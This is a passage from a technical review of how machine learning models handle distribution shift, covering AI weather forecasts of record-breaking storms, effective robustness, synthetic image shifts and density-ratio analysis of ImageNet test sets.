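In most tests of extrapolation, it's hard to rule out that the training data contained examples similar to the test cases. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed the relevant data from the training set in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They use "gray swan" to mean a weather event that is physically possible but stronger than anything in the training data.

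The experiment used FourCastNet, a network that takes a snapshot of the global atmosphere and predicts the one six hours later. Feeding each prediction back in extends the forecast to several days. The training snapshots covered 1979 to 2015 and came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics model. Tropical cyclones are stronger when the air pressure at their centre is lower. In these data, a central pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) corresponds roughly to Category 3 or above, and below 970 hPa to Category 5, the strongest class.

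The researchers made five training sets and trained five networks on each, starting from different random weights. They tested the networks on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

| Snapshots removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| None | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random 25%, but none with strong cyclones | About the same |
| All with tropical pressure below 988 hPa (25%) | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
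| Those below 988 hPa in the tropical Western Pacific | Storms there intensify, many to well below 970 hPa |
| Those below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic | Storms there intensify, many to well below 970 hPa |

The second row controls for the amount of data. Removing a quarter of the snapshots did no noticeable harm as long as the strong cyclones were kept.

For the first three rows, the team ran five networks on 20 storms with 51 slightly different starting conditions each, giving 5,100 forecasts. When the forecasts began a day before a storm reached 988 hPa, the networks trained without strong cyclones predicted some strengthening at first, but it slowed sharply near 988 hPa, the limit of their training data. When the forecasts began a day after the storm passed 988 hPa, these networks predicted that it would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation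 had become unstable and was about to break down.

This looks more like the drift than like a line continuing outwards, but the forecasts return to the edge of the familiar range rather than to its average. They can be falsely reassuring because they make a storm seem weaker than it is. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, every forecast from these networks stayed above 980 hPa for five days, while almost all the forecasts from the networks in the first two rows went below 970 hPa.

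Standard tests did not reveal the problem, because all three groups of networks predicted global weather, cyclone paths and the strength of weak cyclones about equally well.

The training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics, but these didn't help, probably because they work differently. Tropical cyclones get their energy from heat released by condensing water, and their winds peak near the centre. Storms at higher latitudes draw on temperature differences between air masses, and can have very low pressure but weak wind. The training data therefore included both low pressure and the tropics, but not the combination, as with the dog at night.

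Training on strong tropical cyclones in one ocean did help FourCastNet forecast them in another. Networks trained without strong cyclones from the Western Pacific forecast 3 of 13 storms there about as well as networks trained on all the data. They did worse on the other 10, possibly because they had fewer strong storms to learn from. About half of the cyclones in the removed data were in the Western Pacific. This transfer is surprising because FourCastNet's inputs implicitly contain the location.

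In a real cyclone, the inward push of the pressure difference roughly balances the outward effects of rotation. None of the networks tested for this balance reproduced it within about 200 km of the centre. This doesn't explain why the other networks failed, because those trained on all the data also broke the balance and still forecast the storms' strength fairly well.

Sun and colleagues tested only one model and one kind of extreme event. They infer that other AI weather models probably share the limitation because those models learn in a similar way.

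### Record-breaking weather

Later work has looked at events naturally absent from the training data. In April 2024, the area around Dubai received 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, almost twice the training data's maximum of 33 mm for that area. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found that two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third, FuXi, predicted less than 33 mm.

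The training data contained equally heavy rain from similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, and the researchers argue that the models learned from those storms. They call this translocation, as opposed to extrapolation from weaker local storms, for which they found no evidence. They didn't retrain the models from scratch without the similar storms, so their evidence is less conclusive than that from the cyclone experiment.

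Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For each place and calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest winds from 1979 to 2017, then collected every case in 2018 and 2020 that broke one of these records. There were 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone. The AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi mostly beat HRES, the leading European physics-based model, on ordinary weather, but HRES beat all three on the record-breaking cases at nearly every forecast length. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record, as though their forecasts had a soft limit near the old record.

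Zhang and colleagues read this as a structural failure to extrapolate. *Beyond the record* (2026) disputes that, arguing that such errors would appear whether or not a model can extrapolate. A simple example supports the objection. Suppose a raw forecast equals the true departure from normal temperature plus an independent error with mean zero and the same variance. On days 8 degrees above normal, the raw forecast averages 8. Halving every forecast cuts the mean squared error in half, so a model trained to minimize squared error would learn to do it. But the forecast then averages 4 on days 8 degrees above normal, and 2 on days 4 degrees above. The model is better overall but worse on extremes, and the shortfall grows with the extreme, even though the example involves no unfamiliar inputs.

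A related problem is that picking events by their outcome favours models that predict too many extremes. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by picking the cases where the *forecast* broke the record instead, and HRES still did better. However, many of their records are not very novel for a global model, because a record for March may be ordinary for June in the same place, or for March a little further south.

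*Beyond the record* argues that the fairer test is whether a forecast gives a meaningful probability to a record-breaking event. Probabilistic AI models produce many alternative forecasts instead of one average. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have similar trouble because they train on the same history, but *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports that they missed far fewer heat records than the European physics-based ensemble. The study leaves open whether they can forecast cyclones or rainfall beyond the historical record. Only a handful of the 73 studies in the review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) deal explicitly with record-breaking events.

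Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that FGN, a probabilistic model, predicted a cyclone's location better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. FGN still underestimated the strongest winds, but this isn't clear evidence of poor extrapolation, because its main training data, ERA5, also understates cyclone winds. Training on better records of past storms seems to help. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model that was also trained on a global database of historical cyclones. Its forecasts of path, strength and size were as accurate as those that leading operational models made a day or more later.

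None of these later studies removed strong storms from the training data. They show that AI models can forecast many extremes well, but they don't overturn the result for networks trained without strong storms.

### Programs with unfamiliar behaviour or structure

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Voigt, Habeck and Giesen, 2026) separates changes in how often examples occur (frequency) from changes in which examples can occur at all (support), using a task where every possible answer could be listed. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, received 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs and had to write a formula that produced the outputs from the inputs. The formulas used one variable, the four arithmetic operations, sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm and square root, with at most six operations each, which gave about seven million distinct formulas.

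The researchers described each program with two sets of 32 numbers, one for its behaviour (the shape of its graph) and one for its structure (how its operations are nested). For example, *x* + *x* and 2*x* behave identically but have different structures.

To change only the frequencies, they drew training programs in three ways: evenly across behaviours, evenly across structures, or for variety in both. The table shows the percentage of new programs each model got right on the first attempt.

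| Training programs vary in | Tested on varied behaviour | Tested on varied structure | Tested on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 30.5 | 10.6 | 9.9 |
| Structure | 13.2 | 18.4 | 15.5 |
| Both | 18.9 | 19.5 | 19.3 |

The model trained on varied behaviour lost two-thirds of its accuracy when the mix changed. The model trained on variety in both scored about 19% on all three test sets, so the drop doesn't seem to come from harder test programs.

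To change which programs the training data covered, the researchers trained models only on the 80% of programs nearest the centre of each description, then tested them on the outer 20%. Unfamiliar behaviour did not lower the score, which was 13.1% both inside and outside the boundary. Unfamiliar structure lowered the score from 18.8% to 13.0%, a relative loss of about 30%. A model could apparently combine familiar pieces of code to produce an unfamiliar graph, but had trouble writing code with an unfamiliar arrangement.

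The largest loss in the study came from a change of frequency, though Voigt and colleagues stress the change of support. They also didn't train a model on the outer programs, so part of the 5.8-point drop may be because those programs are harder to write.

Larger models did better on both kinds of program, but the gap on programs with unfamiliar structure widened as the models grew. Each equal gain required multiplying the computing power again. The models had only two to eight layers and had to answer without intermediate reasoning steps, so these results are weak evidence about the much larger systems people use for programming in 2026.

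A problem can also be structurally new because it is longer than the training examples. Voigt and colleagues summarize earlier work by Zhou and colleagues, who argue that transformers generalize to longer sequences on a task only if the general method takes up less of the network's capacity than a shortcut tied to particular positions. For example, "output the next symbol" and "copy the first ten positions" both correctly copy training strings of up to ten symbols, but only the first method works on longer strings.

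As with the vision-language models, outsiders can rarely tell which programming problems are new to a commercial language model.

### Learning from examples in a prompt

Language models can also pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. It may not avoid the problem of unfamiliar inputs, even though the prompt supplies examples of the new task.

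Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, analyse this for regression, where each prompt contains noisy points from an unknown curve and the transformer has to predict the value at another point. Here, the reference distribution is a distribution over whole tasks. Let π(*k*) be the share of training tasks of type *k*, and μ(*k*) its share in the test. If the tasks within each type stay the same, the bound on the extra error at test time is

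4*R*√(*C* × *E*) + 2*B*, where *C* = Σ μ(*k*)²/π(*k*).

*R* is a limit on how large the true values can be. *E* measures how far the trained transformer falls short of the ideal predictor on the training tasks. The ideal predictor weighs every possible curve by how common it was in training and how well it fits the prompt. *B* is the ideal predictor's error on the test tasks.

If one type of task makes up 1% of training and all of the test, *C* is 1/0.01 = 100, so the first term is ten times as large as it would be without a shift. Training a larger transformer on more data can compensate by making *E* a hundred times smaller. In simulations, Ma and colleagues trained a transformer on curves of varying smoothness. Its error fell as the curves got smoother, and the results with and without a shift stayed close.

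If the type never appeared in training, π(*k*) is zero and *C* is infinite, however good the transformer is on its training tasks. The bound then can't be used to predict either success or failure. The examples in the prompt help the transformer identify which type of curve it has been given, but the bound covers only the types that appeared in training.

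## What do synthetic shifts show?

When researchers create a distribution shift themselves, they know exactly what changed. The night photos in the earlier comparisons often came from different cameras or streets than the day photos, so a drop in accuracy had several possible causes. Turning a test photo upside down doesn't change the animal, the camera or the correct label, so only the flip can explain a change in the model's answer. The flip also loses no detail, since turning the photo back restores it. A model trained on upside-down photos should do about as well on them as an ordinary model does on upright ones, so almost all of the drop comes from lack of experience with upside-down photos.

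### Effective robustness

The size of the drop in accuracy is a poor way to compare models, because more accurate models often lose fewer points, as the later classifiers did on the re-collected ImageNet test set. Researchers therefore use effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds that of baseline models with the same reference accuracy. The baseline models are usually trained from scratch.

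To find out what the baseline models achieve, researchers plot each one's shifted accuracy against its reference accuracy and fit a line. The points lie much closer to a straight line after a probit transformation, which replaces an accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 97.7% becomes 2. If Φ(*z*) is the share of the curve to the left of *z*, and *a* and *b* are the slope and intercept of the fitted line, then

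predicted shifted accuracy = Φ(*a* × Φ⁻¹(reference accuracy) + *b*)

effective robustness = actual shifted accuracy − predicted shifted accuracy.

Suppose the slope is 1 and the intercept is −0.5. A reference accuracy of 80% becomes 0.84, subtracting 0.5 gives 0.34, and converting back gives a predicted shifted accuracy of 63.4%. A model that actually scores 70% has an effective robustness of 6.6 points. The table compares it with three other invented models.

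| Model | Reference accuracy | Predicted shifted accuracy | Actual shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 63.4% | 63.4% | 0 |
| B | 80% | 63.4% | 70.0% | 6.6 |
| C | 90% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 0 |
| D | 70% | 51.0% | 58.0% | 7.0 |

Model C loses 11.7 points and Model A loses 16.6, but both are exactly on the line, so C is a better classifier without being unusually robust. Model D has the highest effective robustness and the lowest shifted accuracy. Model C is the best choice for a garden camera.

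### Why the points form a line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested how common these trends are. The fitted line had an *R*² of 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models on the re-collected test set, and 0.990 for 790 CIFAR-10 models on photos with artificial fog. Old methods, such as copying the label of the most similar training photo, fell on the same lines as modern networks. Training for longer, or on more photos from the same source, moved a model along the line but not above it.

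They also offer a simple theory in which the examples of each class form a bell-shaped cloud and a linear classifier separates the two clouds. The classifier's accuracy is Φ(*z*), where *z* is the distance from the boundary to the centre of a cloud, divided by the cloud's spread. If a shift multiplies that distance by α and the spread by γ, the new accuracy is Φ((α/γ)*z*). Plotting new accuracy against original accuracy after the probit transformation therefore gives a straight line with slope α/γ. If the shift also moves the centres in a random direction, the result changes by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions, because a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to the one the classifier uses. A pre-trained model could rise above the line if its extra data contained information about the direction in which the centres move.

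The theory explains why the trend is straight, but its line always passes through the point where both accuracies are 50%, so it can't produce the intercept of −0.5 in the example.

It also helps explain why the trend sometimes fails. Suppose one classifier uses a feature with class averages of 3 and −3 and a spread of 3, while another uses a feature with averages of 0.1 and −0.1 and a spread of 0.1. Both have *z* = 1 and an accuracy of 84.1%. Adding random noise with a spread of 1 to each feature increases the spreads to √10 and √1.01, so the accuracies fall to 82.9% and 54.0%. No line could have predicted both results, because the two classifiers had the same accuracy on the reference data. If the noise instead had a spread equal to each feature's original spread, both classifiers would score 76.0%.

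Miller and colleagues found the same contrast in CIFAR-10. *R*² was only 0.44 with equal, independent noise on every pixel, but 0.93 with noise that varied across pixels in the same pattern as the photos. Effective robustness is therefore informative only for shifts where the baseline models form a tight line.

### Four altered versions of ImageNet

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used this measure to test the idea behind their theorem, that pre-training can change a model's behaviour only on inputs outside the support of its reference data. They built two in-support and two out-of-support shifts from ImageNet. In the table, "tint" means that each pixel is 75% its own colour and 25% one added colour.

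| Shift | Reference images | Shifted images | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half have a tint specific to their class, half a random tint | All have a random tint | In-support |
| Label shift | 20% come from 500 randomly chosen classes, 80% from the other 500 | 80% and 20% | In-support |
| Unseen tint | No added tint | All have a random tint | Out-of-support |
| Flip | Upright | Flipped vertically | Out-of-support |

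Both tint shifts use images tinted in the same way, but this kind of image is familiar to one set of models and new to the other. If pre-training helps in only one of these cases, the reason can't be that tinted images are harder.

For the baseline, the researchers trained a ViT-B/32, a mid-sized vision transformer, from scratch on each reference dataset. Training many models would have taken too much compute, so they fitted the line to one model's scores at different stages, from the 50th to the 85th pass through the data. Miller and colleagues had found that a model usually stays on the line as it trains, which supports this shortcut. But if a pre-trained model scores higher on the reference data than the baseline model did at any of those stages, the researchers have to extend the line beyond the fitted points.

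They compared this baseline with two pre-trained models of the same design: CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, and AugReg, which was trained with data augmentation and regularization. They fine-tuned each model in two ways. The standard method updates all the weights from the start, while the other updates only the final layer first and then all the weights. For CLIP, they also tried a third method, in which the final layer starts from written descriptions of the classes. In each case, they chose the learning rate (the size of the training steps) that gave the highest reference accuracy.

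The pre-trained models had almost no effective robustness on the spurious tint and label shifts, but substantial effective robustness on the unseen tint and flip shifts. This is what the theorem suggested, although the theorem covers only logistic regression. The evidence is narrow, since it comes from one network design, two pre-trained models and two shifts of each type. Pre-training may still have helped on the in-support shifts, because a pre-trained model, like Model C, can be more accurate on both the reference and the shifted images and still have an effective robustness of zero.

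### A rare tint and light fine-tuning

The result mostly held when Cohen-Wang and colleagues made the biases in the reference data stronger or weaker. The exception was that pre-trained models showed some effective robustness to a spurious tint shift in which 90% of the reference images had their class's colour. Only 10% of the reference images had a random tint, so the shift was close to out-of-support. The researchers suggest that a pre-trained model may extrapolate better from the few randomly tinted images.

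The density ratio makes "close" more precise. Leaving aside random tints that happen to match the class colour, a randomly tinted image is a tenth as likely under the reference distribution as under the shifted one. The same researchers counted natural photos with a ratio below 0.2 as out-of-support, so by that rule this shift is out-of-support too. Their explanation is plausible, but the label-shift results don't support it. When the rarer classes made up only 10% or 15% of the reference images, the ratio for those classes was also below 0.2, yet effective robustness was slightly negative. The baseline models didn't form a tight line in those two tests, so the tests are weak evidence either way.

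Light fine-tuning produced another exception to the pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned CLIP with a low learning rate or few passes through the data, it had substantial effective robustness even on the spurious tint shift. Before fine-tuning, CLIP can already classify the images but hasn't learned the link between tint and class, and a little training doesn't teach it much about that link. The theorem is about models that have finished training, so it doesn't rule this out. The lightly tuned models generally had lower accuracy on both the reference and the shifted images, like Model D, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues regard the settings as unreasonable in practice. A team with only reference data would normally choose its settings by reference accuracy, so it wouldn't pick these.

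### Withholding values of known factors

Researchers can also create a shift by using images in which they control every factor, such as an object's size and position, and leaving some values out of the training set. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) did this with more than 2,000 models, trained using 17 approaches. The models had to predict each factor's value, such as how far to the right a shape was.

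The researchers trained models on about 30% of each image collection and tested them on the rest, choosing the training images in four ways. A random choice was the control. The other three left out certain combinations of familiar values, certain values in the middle of the range, or all values above a limit. In dSprites, a collection of simple white shapes, positions run from 0 to 31, and the last method removed every position above 24 from the training images.

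The table shows *R*² for a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, trained from scratch. An *R*² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means errors as large as those from always guessing the average.

| Images | Random choice | New combinations | Values in between | Values beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites: flat shapes | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Shapes3D: rendered objects in a room | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
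| CelebGlow: generated faces | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| MPI3D: photos of objects on a robotic arm | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

Values beyond the limit caused a large drop in every collection. In the photos of the robotic arm, new combinations and in-between values were almost as harmful. Schott and colleagues think this is because the scenes are more realistic, with rotations in depth and partly hidden objects.

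The numbering of the factors may also be part of the reason. For the in-between test on the arm, the researchers withheld the middle one of three heights, one of six object colours and one of three background colours. A model can't infer the number assigned to an unfamiliar colour unless the numbers follow some visible order. A model may therefore have been unable to work out some of the answers, however accurately it represented the scene.

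When only one factor took an unfamiliar value, the models still predicted the other factors nearly as well as before, though less consistently. A model that had never seen such a large heart could misjudge its size but still locate it. This agrees with the earlier experiment in which models named the colours of unfamiliar shapes perfectly. The cat detector has to ignore the lighting rather than report it, so misjudging an unfamiliar brightness would do no harm if the model could still recognize the ears.

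Schott and colleagues also examined the direction of the errors by calculating

*r* = |prediction − average| / |true value − average|.

Almost all the ratios were between 0 and 1, so the researchers conclude that the models fall back towards the average of the training data. This resembles the drift towards a constant in image classifiers, but a ratio between 0 and 1 doesn't show how far back the predictions go. Suppose the training positions run from 0 to 24, with an average of 12, and the true position is 30. A prediction of 12 gives a ratio of 0, a prediction of 24 gives 0.67, and a prediction of 27 gives 0.83. The second prediction stops at the edge of the training range, as the cyclone forecasts did, and the third extrapolates halfway from there to the true position.

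In a control experiment, the researchers gave a small network the true factors as input, so that it only had to copy them to its output. It scored above 0.99 even on withheld values. ReLU networks should do well at this task, since copying is a linear function. The difficulty therefore lies in inferring the factors from pixels.

Pre-training on ImageNet gave mixed results. For values beyond the limit, it raised the ResNet-50's score on the photos of the robotic arm from 0.22 to 0.54. With pre-training, the score was lower on computer renderings of the same scenes (0.11, down from 0.15) and on Shapes3D (0.46, down from 0.63). Scores on the renderings and Shapes3D varied a lot between runs, so these drops aren't evidence that pre-training did harm, but it clearly didn't help as it did with the real photos.

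### Training on one kind of noise and testing on another

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks from scratch on distorted photos and then tested them on other distortions. The networks sorted images into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, bottle and truck, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

Two of the distortions look much alike to people. Salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white, while uniform noise adds a random amount, up to a fixed limit, to every pixel. When tested on uniform noise, a network trained on it did better than people, but one trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better than guessing.

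One possible explanation is that the network learns a method specific to the noise it was trained on. If salt-and-pepper noise has replaced 35% of the pixels, the other 65% are unchanged, so a network can do well by ignoring pixels that are completely black or white. This method fails under uniform noise, which changes almost every pixel. Nothing in the training images favored a method that would work on both.

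People can do better than networks without special training. Geirhos and colleagues collected 82,880 judgements from people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second, and compared them with three networks trained on ordinary photos. People and networks did about equally well on minor colour changes, but people did better on all the other distortions, including blur, rotation and uniform noise. The researchers didn't collect human data for salt-and-pepper noise, but informal comparisons suggested that people would find it about as hard as uniform noise.

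The networks' mistakes also complicate the idea that classifiers drift towards the mix of labels in their training data. With strong uniform noise, one network called almost everything a bottle. The network's probability for each of the 16 categories was the sum of its probabilities for the ImageNet classes in that category. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog, so a network that spread its probability evenly over all the classes would have answered "dog", not "bottle". The fallback answer also changed with the distortion, which wouldn't happen if every unfamiliar image led to the same constant output.

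*Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) reanalyses these human judgements alongside networks trained on one distortion or on mixtures of them. Other recent studies control the shift differently. They include the 2025 comparison, which used chosen combinations of image attributes, and the 2026 experiment on unfamiliar programs.

### Shifts of graded strength

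Models must be tested at several strengths of a shift to show whether accuracy falls gradually or suddenly as the shift gets stronger. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added noise to handwritten digits at ten levels. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, each level increased the standard deviation of the noise by 0.08. They trained models on clean digits and the mildest noise, using ordinary training and more than 20 specialized methods. The table shows accuracy for the three models of each kind that did best at level 4.

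| Network and training method | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% |
| Small network, CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| Small network, Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-50, Mixup | 85.4% | 49.2% | 26.6% |

With ordinary training, the small network lost 30 points between levels 4 and 5. CAD and Mixup (which trains on blends of two images) were almost equal at level 4 but more than ten points apart at level 6. Testing only at level 4 would not have shown the drop or the gap between the two methods. The ranking also depended on network size, as Mixup did better than ordinary training in the small network but worse than ordinary training in the larger one.

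The researchers picked the models that scored best at level 4, which exaggerates the falls somewhat because some of those models were probably lucky at that level or specially suited to it. The digits also become harder to read as the noise increases, so some of each fall may have been unavoidable, but the table includes no models trained on the stronger noise to show how much.

Maps of which pixels influenced the answers suggest why the methods differed. The model with ordinary training relied on small local details of the digits, which noise corrupts first, while the CAD model relied more on their overall shape. Both models did very well on clean digits, so they are a real example of two classifiers that perform alike on reference data even though they use different features.

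Li and colleagues also tested whether training on a strong shift prepares a model for milder ones. It generally did for noise, but adding strongly rotated digits to the training set gave only limited protection at smaller angles, and sometimes made models worse on slightly rotated digits than models trained only on upright ones. A team that adds midnight photos to its daytime photos therefore can't assume that the model will also work at dusk. Whether it does depends on whether darkness affects the model more like noise or more like rotation, and the team would need some dusk photos to find out.

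The same study complicates the result for the unseen tint and the flip. The researchers trained a new final layer on top of CLIP to recognize clean digits and compared it with a ResNet-50 trained from scratch. The two were equally accurate on clean digits, but at the mildest level of noise, the version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50 was more than 40 points less accurate than the model trained from scratch. The researchers suspect that this kind of noise is rare in CLIP's pre-training data. On rotated digits, CLIP was slightly worse at small angles and much better at large ones.

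Noisy digits are out of support for a model that has seen only clean ones, so pre-training doesn't help with every out-of-support shift. However, the two studies differ in other ways. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on ordinary photos, whereas Li and colleagues trained only the final layer, on digits that don't look much like the photos CLIP mostly learned from.

### What artificial shifts miss

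Researchers know how a synthetic shift differs from the reference data, but usually not how it differs from the pre-training data. CLIP's pre-training data may include many tinted or upside-down pictures, so the model's effective robustness on those shifts could come from training on similar images.

A synthetic shift can also change more than one thing. Geirhos and colleagues turned their images grey and reduced the contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise, so a network that fails on them could partly be failing because of the low contrast. In dSprites, a square looks the same after a quarter turn, so no model can tell which of several angles is correct. When Schott and colleagues limited the rotations to less than a quarter turn, the ResNet-50's score in the random control rose from 0.93 to 1.00. Its extrapolation score rose only from 0.57 to 0.69, so the ambiguity explained only part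 of the poor performance.

Researchers also tend to choose changes that are easy to program, which may not behave like those in real photos. For example, independent noise on every pixel is one of the simplest distortions to define, but it is also one of the distortions for which a model's accuracy on the original images is the worst predictor of its accuracy on the distorted ones.

Several things change at once between day and night. A trail camera may switch to infrared, moving animals blur, and different species appear. Researchers can combine artificial changes, but they have to decide which to include and how strong to make each.

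Suppose the garden camera's owner tries to imitate night by dimming the daytime photos to a tenth of their brightness. Dimming never changes the class that a logistic regression on pixel brightnesses predicts, so the test would show no loss of accuracy for such a model, even if it did badly on real night photos.

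## What do natural shifts show?

Researchers study natural shifts by collecting test data from a different real source, such as another hospital or a later year. Real night photos include all the effects of darkness, so researchers don't have to choose which ones to imitate. However, they also don't have a list of what changed, and the new data nearly always mix inputs that the reference distribution could have produced with inputs that it couldn't.

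### Three test sets for ImageNet models

Cohen-Wang and colleagues studied three test sets that use ImageNet's classes. ImageNet-V2, the re-collected test set on which accuracy fell by 11% to 14%, contains 10,000 photos. ImageNet Sketch contains 50,889 sketches and line drawings. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 "renditions", such as paintings, cartoons and sculptures, of 200 of the 1,000 classes. Even the sketches vary in how much they resemble photos, from a carefully shaded drawing of a dog that can look almost like a black-and-white photo to an outline in a few pen strokes that looks nothing like one.

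The researchers tested 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet and 55 pre-trained models fine-tuned on it. The accuracies of the 78 models fell close to a line, which served as the baseline for effective robustness (how far a model's accuracy on shifted data lies above that line). Some of the pre-trained models had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet Sketch, but on ImageNet-V2 the highest among the 55 was 1.80 points. The largest of them had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion image-text pairs, so small scale is unlikely to explain the low figure. Because the same models were tested on both datasets, the difference must come from the test sets.

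Some researchers use "effective robustness" for a different quantity. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), which uses the same three test sets and one other, defines it as shifted accuracy divided by reference accuracy. Two of the invented models from earlier get different scores under this definition. Model A's accuracy fell from 80% to 63.4%, a ratio of 79%, while Model C's fell from 90% to 78.3%, a ratio of 87%. But both models were exactly on the line, so neither was unusually robust in the sense used here.

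### Estimating the density ratio with a classifier

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used density ratios to separate familiar images from new ones. The ratio is low for an image that is much rarer in the reference distribution than in the shifted one.

For the sketches, they mixed 100,000 ImageNet images with the sketch collection and trained a classifier to tell which source an image came from. Let *P*(ref | *x*) and *P*(shift | *x*) be the probabilities it gives to the two sources for image *x*, and let *P*(ref) and *P*(shift) be the sources' shares of the mixture. If *p*(*x*) is the density of *x* in the mixture, Bayes' rule gives

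*p*ref(*x*) = *P*(ref | *x*) × *p*(*x*) / *P*(ref)

*p*shift(*x*) = *P*(shift | *x*) × *p*(*x*) / *P*(shift).

Dividing the first line by the second cancels *p*(*x*):

density ratio = [*P*(ref | *x*) / *P*(shift | *x*)] × [*P*(shift) / *P*(ref)].

The second bracket corrects for the mixture having about two ImageNet images for every sketch. Because of that imbalance, a classifier that had learned nothing would give every image a 66% chance of coming from ImageNet. The correction turns that into a ratio of 1, as it should.

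Suppose the classifier gives a sketch a 10% chance of coming from ImageNet. Its density ratio is

(0.10 / 0.90) × (50,889 / 100,000) ≈ 0.057.

This is below the cut-off of 0.2, so the sketch counts as out-of-support. The table shows how the images divided and the probability an image needs to count as in-support. That probability follows from the formula and the size of each test set.

| Test set | Probability needed | In-support images | Out-of-support images |
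|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 67% | 1,920 | 8,080 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 28% | 162 | 50,727 |
| ImageNet-R | 40% | 588 | 29,412 |

The researchers fine-tuned a large CLIP model as the classifier. They divided each test set into ten parts and estimated the ratios in each part with a classifier trained on the other nine, because a classifier could memorize where its training images came from.

The method also requires accurate probabilities, and large networks are often overconfident. The researchers therefore multiplied the classifier's scores by a constant, chosen to minimize the logistic loss on a calibration set. This can move an image across the cut-off. For example, a sketch with a score of −4.6 has a 1% chance of coming from ImageNet and a ratio of 0.005. A constant of 0.2 would change the score to −0.92, raising the probability to 28.5% and the ratio to just above 0.2. After the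 correction, the researchers sorted the images into 100 groups by predicted probability and found that the predictions closely matched the actual share of ImageNet images in each group.

### Gains on familiar and new images

On ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R, the pre-trained models had much higher average effective robustness on the out-of-support images than on the in-support ones. On ImageNet-V2, they had very little effective robustness on either group.

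The out-of-support images were typically harder, and a harder test leaves more room for improvement, which could explain the contrast. To check, Cohen-Wang and colleagues defined an image's difficulty as the share of 77 baseline models that misclassified it. They then weighted the out-of-support images so their mix of difficulties matched that of the in-support images.

In an invented example, half of the in-support images are easy and half are hard, while 10% of the out-of-support images are easy and 90% are hard. If pre-training adds 2 points of accuracy on easy out-of-support images and 12 on hard ones, the average gain is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 11 points. Reweighting the out-of-support images to match the in-support mix gives easy images a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and hard ones a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, and the average gain falls to 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 12 = 7 points.

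In the real data, matching also reduced effective robustness on the out-of-support images, but on ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R it was still well above the level for in-support images.

This check is probably stricter than it should be. A baseline model may misclassify a drawing because the drawing is ambiguous or because the model has no experience with drawings, and the measure of difficulty includes both kinds of error. Matching therefore gives extra weight to drawings that models trained from scratch already classify correctly, where pre-training can help least.

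### Distinguishable images and new images

The in-support side of the comparison has only 162 sketches. For an accuracy near 50%, that gives a 95% margin of error of about 8 points, compared with 0.4 points for the other 50,727 sketches. Part of this error cancels out in effective robustness because the baseline models were tested on the same sketches. Averaging over 55 models doesn't remove the rest because they were all tested on those sketches too. The 588 in-support images from ImageNet-R show the same contrast with a margin of about 4 points, so the finding doesn't depend on the sketches alone.

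The split of ImageNet-V2 raises a different problem. An image can be easy for a classifier to distinguish from the reference data without being new in a way that matters for the task. The classifier placed 81% of the images out-of-support, yet Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that the two groups are hard to tell apart by eye. The out-of-support images all have ratios below 0.2, so if the estimates are right, images like them make up 81% of ImageNet-V2 but less than 0.2 × 81%, or about 16%, of ImageNet. The classifier has apparently found a real difference between the two sources, but it might be something like file compression, which has little to do with recognizing a dog.

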